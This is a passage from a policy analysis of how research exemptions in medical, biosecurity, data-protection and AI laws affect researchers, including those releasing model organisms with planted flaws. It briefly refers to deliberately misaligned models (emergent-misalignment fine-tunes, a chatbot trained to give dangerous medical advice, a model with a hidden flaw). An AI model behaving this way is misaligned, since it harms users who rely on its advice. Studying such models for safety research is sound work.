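Britain and Italy provide the most informative contrast. Italy waived fees for academic trials, helped with the cost of the drugs and taxed pharmaceutical companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research. In 2009 it also introduced minimum insurance requirements, and the number of academic trials fell for the first time in eight years. Britain's system had been simpler before the new requirements, which its research ethics committees over-interpreted. Local health trusts also added their own reviews.

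But the British decline had begun by 2003, before the directive took effect, so the directive cannot explain all of it. Hartmann also had no comparison group outside the EU and warns that unmeasured factors may have affected the results.

Berendt, Hakansson and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the GCP Directive on academic drug trials*, found that trial numbers in Denmark fell steadily throughout the study period, with no link to the directive. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the directive look responsible for the decline. The same problem applies to Finland, where *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports that academic drug trials fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010. Berendt and colleagues suggest that Danish academics coped because university hospitals had support units to help them follow the required standards. This is plausible, but they did not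 test it.

Cancer researchers reported some of the largest effects. EORTC, a European cancer research network, reported that trial costs rose by 85% and new trials fell by 63%, according to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*. The *Eurocan plus report* concluded that the directive had at least doubled costs. Cancer trials are demanding, so these figures may not be typical.

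Some researchers changed the kind of work they did. Between 2002 and 2017, a group of childhood cancer specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland went from running 33 trials of how best to use existing treatments to 2, and from 1 clinical registry to 28. Registries record what happens to patients without assigning treatments. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* notes that Germany's national statistics do not really show the 25% fall in trials that EU officials had described. The shift is visible only when studies are separated by type and by who ran them. *Pan-European Sarcoma Trials* reports that researchers studying sarcoma, another cancer, kept existing trials going to avoid applying for new ones.

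The EU passed Regulation 536/2014 to replace the directive. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* describes its aims as simpler and more uniform procedures. The regulation did not apply until January 2022, nearly 18 years after the directive's deadline. Some academics still want further changes. *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*, published in October 2026, proposes EU rules that would match each study's burden to its risk.

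### Dangerous pathogens

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could cause great harm if released. At first, laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received one. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress also required laboratories to register any they possessed and submit staff for background checks. Possessing a dangerous agent without a justified purpose can now lead to ten years in prison.

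*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared published papers on anthrax and Ebola with a control, papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers, more new authors and more collaboration between institutions. But authors also left the field faster, which did not happen with the control, and each paper cost much more.

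| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Relative to the control, costs rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The usual summary, a two- to fivefold rise, does not adjust for the control's increase.

Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, points out that the study did not account for the type of research or the rising cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The criticism is sound, although Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select-agent programme, and so had some reason to defend it. Funding also surged after the attacks, and a field that suddenly receives far more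 money will often produce fewer papers per dollar for a while.

Interviews suggest that the rules caused at least part of the rise. Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, said that every researcher the team spoke to complained about paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that they had to record exact volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same laboratory. Other researchers had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Even so, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

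International collaboration on anthrax shrank only in research that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria, and the rules barely touched most of that research. The rules may have deterred people they did not cover, but something else could equally have caused the decline. Some laboratories reportedly destroyed their collections rather than register them. Morse considers the evidence anecdotal and notes that some collections might have been lost anyway because of poor funding. An AI laboratory deciding whether to document or delete a model from 2022 would face a similar choice.

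### Data protection in Europe

Evidence about the GDPR, which Wernick and Meding use as a precedent for the AI Act, is the weakest of the four. Peloquin and colleagues' *Disruptive and Avoidable* (2020) explains how the law can obstruct the reuse of stored health data and tissue samples, but it is a legal analysis and does not count lost projects.

*What GDPR and the Health Research Regulations (HRRs) mean for Ireland* is also a legal analysis. It describes explicit consent as similar to HIPAA's authorisation but more burdensome, and finds that Irish researchers have had much the same problems as American ones. But the GDPR does not require consent for all health research. Ireland made explicit consent the normal requirement in its own regulations, so the Irish experience partly reflects a national choice, as do the differences between Britain and Italy.

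### A record that improved published results

Trial registration is the best example of required documentation helping science. In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where researchers describe a trial and state the main outcome they plan to measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

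The most likely explanation for the fall is that registration stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Standard heart treatment had also improved, which made further benefits harder to find, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

A registry can also reveal unpublished work, which a search of journals alone would miss. *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials* used EudraCT, a European database of approved drug trials, to find academic trials in Denmark and follow them up years later.

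### What made some rules heavier than others

| Rule | What a researcher needs before starting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | Patients' authorisation or a board's waiver | Recruitment down 54% to 80% in one study, and about one in ten researchers held back a project |
| Clinical Trials Directive | Ethical approval and a regulator's authorisation | Academic trials down 57% in Britain and up 70% in Italy |
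| Select-agent rules | A registered, secure laboratory and background checks | More papers, but at a much higher cost each |
| Trial registration | A public database entry | Far fewer positive results in large heart trials |
| AI training data summary | Nothing, as the duty begins at release | None measured yet |

Compliance rules hindered research most where researchers needed permission before they could proceed. The clearest example is the Pittsburgh study, where recruitment rose and fell with the hospital's willingness to grant waivers. Hartmann attributes part of the decline in Britain and Germany to researchers having to wait for the regulator's authorisation instead of just notifying it.

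Fixed costs also harm small projects more than large ones. An academic trial has no future sales to pay for monitoring and insurance. Italy's experience suggests that funding can offset this disadvantage, at least until another fixed cost is added.

Unclear scope and severe penalties together seem to encourage refusal. Under HIPAA, hospitals had the same reason as a university's lawyers to refuse when in doubt. The National Academies therefore recommended that the government circulate examples of good practice and protect board members from civil suits over good-faith decisions, neither of which would have required weaker privacy rules.

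There are too few cases to tell how much each feature matters on its own. Trial registration requires little time or money, has clear rules and needs no gatekeeper's approval, so any of these features could explain why it did so little harm.

### Which findings apply to AI researchers

A training data summary is much more like a registration form than an ethics approval. Nobody has to approve it, there are no patients to recruit, and it takes a few hours for a small model. The large falls in recruitment and trial numbers are therefore poor predictors of its effect. The costs of pathogen research are also poor predictors, because they include guards and reinforced laboratories, which a student working on a laptop does not need.

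The finding that about one in ten researchers held back a project is more relevant, because it reflects researchers' expectations as well as the work involved. For AI, the figure looks more like an upper limit than a forecast, since HIPAA allowed an outside committee to refuse. It would be too low if the documentation duty extended to the base model's training data.

Institutional caution could carry over to AI safety research, but the effect would probably be weaker. Hospitals could block a study because they held the records, whereas a university does not control access to Hugging Face, and a student can upload a model without asking anyone. The risk would increase if universities required legal approval for uploads, because that would turn a simple disclosure into a permission system that neither California nor the EU has asked for.

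Independent researchers without a university have no compliance office to stop them, but also no one to explain the rules, whereas Danish trial researchers had support units. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise to comply. When the duty is only to write a short summary, lack of expertise is probably the main problem. Many independent researchers may not know about the duty and upload their models anyway. The number of uploads would then hold steady, but the researchers would be unknowingly breaking the law.

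The shift from trials to registries suggests that documentation mandates could also change how AI researchers work. For example, they could keep using older models that someone has already documented, much as the sarcoma researchers prolonged their old trials. A count of papers would not show this or private sharing, just as Germany's national statistics did not show the decline in academic cancer trials.

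Training data summaries offer only some of the benefits of trial registration. Trial registries work because researchers commit to a hypothesis before they know the results, and because the entry remains even if they never publish. AI researchers write a training data summary when they release a model, so it cannot show whether they changed their hypothesis along the way, and it doesn't cover models they decided not to release. It can still help others compare released models if it names the datasets.

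A rule's measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Weekly recruitment to a cancer prevention study among American veterans fell from 7 patients before HIPAA to 1.9 immediately afterwards. It returned to 7.1 after the team redesigned its recruitment, then settled at 5.2. A survey of AI researchers now might likewise measure the disruption at its worst, and a second survey two or three years later would show how much of it lasted.

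## How research exemptions are worded

American hospitals refused research that HIPAA allowed, partly because they were unsure what the law permitted. A vague research exemption could make universities just as cautious about releasing AI models. Legislators have used at least six tests to decide who is exempt from a law's duties.

| What the clause tests | Example | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
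| Purpose | EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" |
| Stage | EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | "prior to their being placed on the market" |
| Institution | New York's RAISE Act | "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" |
| Revenue | RAISE Act, definition of a large developer | "in excess of five hundred million dollars" |
| Compute | RAISE Act, definition of a frontier model | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
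| Audience | China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, Article 2 | No generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China (paraphrased) |

The Chinese clause names research institutions among the bodies it exempts, but they qualify on the same condition as companies, which is that the public cannot use the service. Revenue and compute tests do not mention research, yet they exempt many researchers because nobody has to decide what counts as science.

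Some laws combine tests. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, protected public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest if it followed ethics and privacy rules. Another clause covered pre-release testing, except under real-world conditions. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so these clauses are more useful as drafting examples than as a guide to current rights. The research clause is still unusual and worth copying because publishing helps a researcher qualify, whereas publishing puts the exemption at risk under the EU's wording.

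### The American frontier laws

American states have mostly exempted researchers from their main AI safety laws by applying those laws only to very large models. The laws require safety plans and incident reports, not training data summaries, but lawmakers will probably reuse their definitions in future documentation rules.

California's SB 1047 was the first major test of this approach. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on an early draft, explains that the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as smaller models expected to match what a model of that size could do in 2024. Because training methods improve every year, the second criterion would have applied to ever cheaper models, eventually including some that a university could afford. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by deciding that its model could not cause massive harm and filing an explanation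 with a new state office.

The final bill dropped the performance test and that exemption. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training run used roughly 75 million times less compute than that threshold.

Academics still disagreed sharply about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that it would discourage open-source development and leave students without suitable models to work on. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill as a bare minimum. The two sides disagreed mainly about how companies would react, since almost no academic would have been a developer under the bill.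 If a company is responsible for what others do with its weights, it has a reason not to publish them, and no exemption for universities would change that. Legislators added the $10 million floor later that month, which gave more protection to people who fine-tune models but left the original company responsible for small modifications.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the dispute over the bill was never resolved. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

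A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. The law mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan for managing risks that could lead to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer, so extending the law to smaller groups would take another vote.

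SB 53 has no broad exemption for universities, according to a comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This hardly matters for now, because the larger Apertus model, one of the biggest that any public research institution has trained, used only about a fifteenth of the compute threshold for a frontier model. The lack of an exemption could become important if academics gained access to much more computing power. SB 53 itself set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster for AI research and safety testing.

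### What happened to New York's university carve-out

New York's legislators exempted universities from the start. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, defined a large developer as someone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. It excluded accredited colleges and universities in any location, to the extent that they were doing academic research.

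Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53 and take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments also removed distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

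The university carve-out survived in a different form. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026), nothing in the act applies to accredited universities "in New York state" to the extent that they engage in academic research on AI models. This exempts them from more of the act than the 2025 carve-out, which only kept universities out of one definition, but it covers fewer universities. A university in Boston could not use it, even though the act can apply to models from outside the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

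The switch from compute spending to revenue makes the exemption more important. No university spends $100 million on training frontier models, but many large research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. Without the exemption, a university with that much revenue that trained a single frontier model would have the same duties as a large company. Section 1426 also exempts Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium, the kind of project that California has left uncovered.

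Universities were nevertheless among the opponents of the RAISE Act. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against it that may have reached more than two million people. The 2025 text already protected academic research, so the campaign is poor evidence that the universities feared the act's duties would apply to them. They may have worried about losing access to companies' models, as Li did, or they may have belonged to a coalition whose other members disliked the bill.

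New York's compute test could apply to people who only fine-tune models. The definitions published by the New York State Senate count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company releases the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a student fine-tunes it for ten minutes. On a literal reading, the student now has a frontier model, because the company's compute counts towards the total. The legislature probably meant to count only each developer's own compute, and the heaviest duties would not apply to someone with a student's income. The EU's one-third rule and SB 1047's separate fine-tuning threshold both avoid this problem, and New York could copy either.

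Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, it will require annual independent audits of large developers, a requirement California had dropped from SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) both group it with the California and New York laws. All three laws apply to companies far larger than any group that makes model organisms. California may still revise its thresholds, since a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

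### Researchers in the federal proposals

Three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), concerns frontier laboratories and does not mention academic or independent researchers. A discussion draft existed by 4 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

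A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains wording that would help outside evaluators. Under its July 2026 text, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving someone access to it "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". The company could therefore let an independent team test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The clause would not protect a team that then published its own modified version of the model.

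The July text also let officials raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could have extended the bill to smaller laboratories. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no research exemption. Representative Trahan has since revised the bill. As Hashim and colleagues note, neither the revised bill nor the other two leading federal proposals would now override stronger state laws, so a researcher's duties would continue to vary by state.

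### The European dispute over "scientific research"

A purpose test depends on what counts as research, which the EU is debating. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of research to the GDPR. Under the proposal, research must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

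The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal have since proposed opposing versions. Wyber reports that Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would remove the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Kaljurand's version would probably cover a university safety group but could exclude a company's interpretability team, even one that published everything.

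Other amendments would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating an AI system can be scientific research if it meets the general conditions. Some, from far-left and far-right parties, would instead exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI altogether. Wyber notes that this exclusion would fit poorly with the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe. Some members would prefer no definition because they fear that any definition would become a basis for weaker data protection. As of late September 2026, the committees still had to work through all these amendments.

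An exclusion would matter most to teams that train on web text containing personal data. The GDPR poses little risk to a student who trains a model organism on data about invented patients, with or without an exclusion.

The definition would not automatically apply to the AI Act, though courts might look to it for guidance. If it excluded AI training, they would have good reason not to use it, because Article 2(6) exempts models made for research, and that exemption would make little sense if training a model could never be research.

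Existing EU texts only hint at what counts as scientific research. Stephen Wyber observes in *Mission without definition no more?* (Kluwer Copyright Blog) that recital 109 of the AI Act mentions "non-professional" and "scientific research" purposes as alternatives, which suggests that scientific research is professional work. This should not hurt independent researchers, because the recital covers both purposes, so a hobbyist who could not prove that a project was science could rely on the "non-professional" wording.

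Recital 25 of the Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, is better worded. It covers research at any institution, however structured or funded, but excludes work by a business that aims to develop, enhance or optimise products or services. Legislators could use the same distinction in an AI law without giving universities special status, but it would be hard to apply at companies whose safety research also improves their products.

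### Five projects

Suppose a legislature required anyone who trains or modifies a model to describe the training data, and then added one of the six exemptions. The table applies each exemption to five projects. In the first two, a student at a New York university and a researcher with no institution upload identical model organisms for anyone to download. The third is a 7-billion-parameter model from a university, also in New York, and the fourth is a 32-billion-parameter model from a non-profit. Both have public weights, and each was trained on 6 trillion tokens. In the fifth, an academic fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service and publishes only a paper.

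| Exemption | Student's organism | Unaffiliated researcher's organism | University's 7B model | Non-profit's 32B model with public demo | Study through a company's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole scientific purpose | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably covered | Exempt |
| Before release | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Accredited university in the state | Probably exempt | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt if the university is in the state |
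| Revenue up to $500 million | Exempt unless the university is the developer | Exempt | Covered at a large university | Exempt | Exempt unless the university is the developer |
| Compute up to 10²⁶ FLOP | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear if the company's compute counts |
| Not offered to the public | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Stage and audience tests give the same results here, and they help only researchers who release nothing, who are the least likely to need help. A team could satisfy an audience test by approving each download request, but it would then have a reason to favour people it knows.

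The institution test treats two identical files differently. A university lawyer can apply it easily, but it leaves out people such as cds-jb, whose model page was among the best documented in the emergent misalignment family. It is also unclear whether the clause covers the student, because it protects universities and the student may have uploaded the model from a personal account.

The revenue test gives the oddest result. It exempts an unaffiliated researcher and a mid-sized AI company, but not a small laboratory at a university with a large hospital, because the hospital's revenue counts toward the university's total. Legislators could fix this by counting only revenue from AI products.

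A compute threshold gives the clearest answers if it is high enough and applies only to the developer's own training. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the university's model is about 400 times too small to be covered and the non-profit's about 90 times too small. At the EU's general threshold of 10²³, both would be covered, and only the organisms would clearly remain exempt. But a compute test doesn't measure what a model does. It would exempt a chatbot trained to give dangerous medical advice as readily as a harmless classifier. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047.

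### The case against broad exemptions

Companies have a financial reason to call their products research. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. They study what they call avoision, conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The research exemption in Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could organise its work as research and development while keeping the findings secret.

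Exempt work could also end up in products later. Yew and colleagues describe data laundering, in which a dataset released only for research is used commercially. A company might not need to plan this, because it could move a project into its research division knowing that the same engineers would probably reuse the data or model elsewhere.

Whaling is a discouraging precedent for research exemptions. The International Whaling Commission allowed hunting for scientific research, and Japan used this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. American patent law is less discouraging, because courts rejected several defendants' claims that their money-making activities were experimental use. A research exemption is therefore much safer if somebody outside the exempt organisation can check whether the work really is research.

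Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the AI Act has been documented so far, and they rely on reasoning and older cases. Much of their concern also involves secrecy. They cite scholars who think it would be unfair for companies to claim the research exemption while withholding their results. Limiting the exemption to people who publish their weights and methods would meet this objection and suit most safety research.

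If an exemption required only publication, a large company could use open releases to avoid describing its training data. Writing a summary may take a student an afternoon, but it could expose a company that trained on pirated books to a lawsuit, so such a company would gain a great deal from the exemption. A size limit would prevent this more reliably than inquiring into the company's motives.

A company might also pay a university to train a model under the university's exemption. A legislature could withdraw the exemption if a company controls the research organisation or has privileged access to its results, as the Hamburg court asked about LAION. If a company later sells a model trained under the exemption, the legislature could make that company responsible for documenting it, rather than the original researcher.

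A separate objection to exempting researchers is that they might release a hazardous model. A published model cannot be recalled, and a sincere scientific purpose does not make it safer. However, excusing researchers from the training data summary would remove very little protection against such releases, because someone could comply fully with AB 2013 and still release a model that helps people make a biological weapon.

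The objection is much stronger against exemptions from an entire law. Section 1426 exempts New York's universities from the RAISE Act's safety and incident reporting duties as well as its paperwork. This has little practical effect while no university trains models large enough for the Act to cover. If one did, there would be no good reason to let it leave a dangerous incident unreported. A narrower exemption could remove publication and paperwork duties but keep incident reporting.

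Documentation requirements sometimes protect people. A full exemption from them would have left the developers of the flawed financial-advice model on Featherless with no legal reason to prevent the host's misleading description.

### Three ways to protect researchers

The simplest remedy would be a clear right to publish. A legislature could specify that releasing weights, code or data to support research findings does not by itself make someone a provider or developer. This would settle Wernick and Meding's question about academic uploads and protect the first three projects in the table. The non-profit could release its weights but would probably have to document its public demo. But a right to publish research would reopen the argument over what counts as research, and it would also let people release models without a warning.

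A short-form notice would avoid both problems. Anyone below a compute limit could replace the full disclosure with a few lines that name the base model, describe the new data in general terms and state any flaw the researchers planted. In the earlier example of a student's California disclosure, dropping the checks on copyright, licences and personal information would cut the work from an hour and three-quarters to about half an hour. Copyright owners would lose a little information about models trained on synthetic text and more about models trained on a web crawl, so a legislature might limit the short form to fine-tuning.

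The early SB 1047 draft had a similar limited duty exemption, but it required the developer to determine that a model could not cause massive harm, which few students could certify with confidence. A notice should require only facts the researcher already knows. It should also allow delayed disclosure for blind tests, perhaps by letting the organisers of an open contest state only that a model has a hidden flaw, then describe the flaw once the contest ends.

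The third option is a conditional safe harbor in statute. Unlike a company's promise not to sue, it would bind regulators and public prosecutors. Researchers would escape penalties if, for example, they labelled the model as experimental, did not sell access to it and corrected any missing documentation within 30 days of a request. The correction period would especially help independent researchers who did not know about the law, because they could comply once they were told about it. However, each condition would give a cautious lawyer another reason to doubt that the researcher is protected. A condition that is easy to check, such as whether the page carries a label, would therefore be better than a vague one such as "acted responsibly".

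A short-form notice with a correction period looks best for model organisms. It treats the student and the unaffiliated researcher alike, and hosts such as Featherless would have an accurate description to copy. A right to publish combined with a size limit would help more with the university's 7-billion-parameter model, because it has no base model and its training text probably includes copyrighted work.

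The EU could do part of this without amending the AI Act, because the Commission could explain in its promised guidance that an ordinary academic upload is not a commercial activity. California's AB 2013 names no agency that could issue such guidance, so a dependable exemption there would need a new law.
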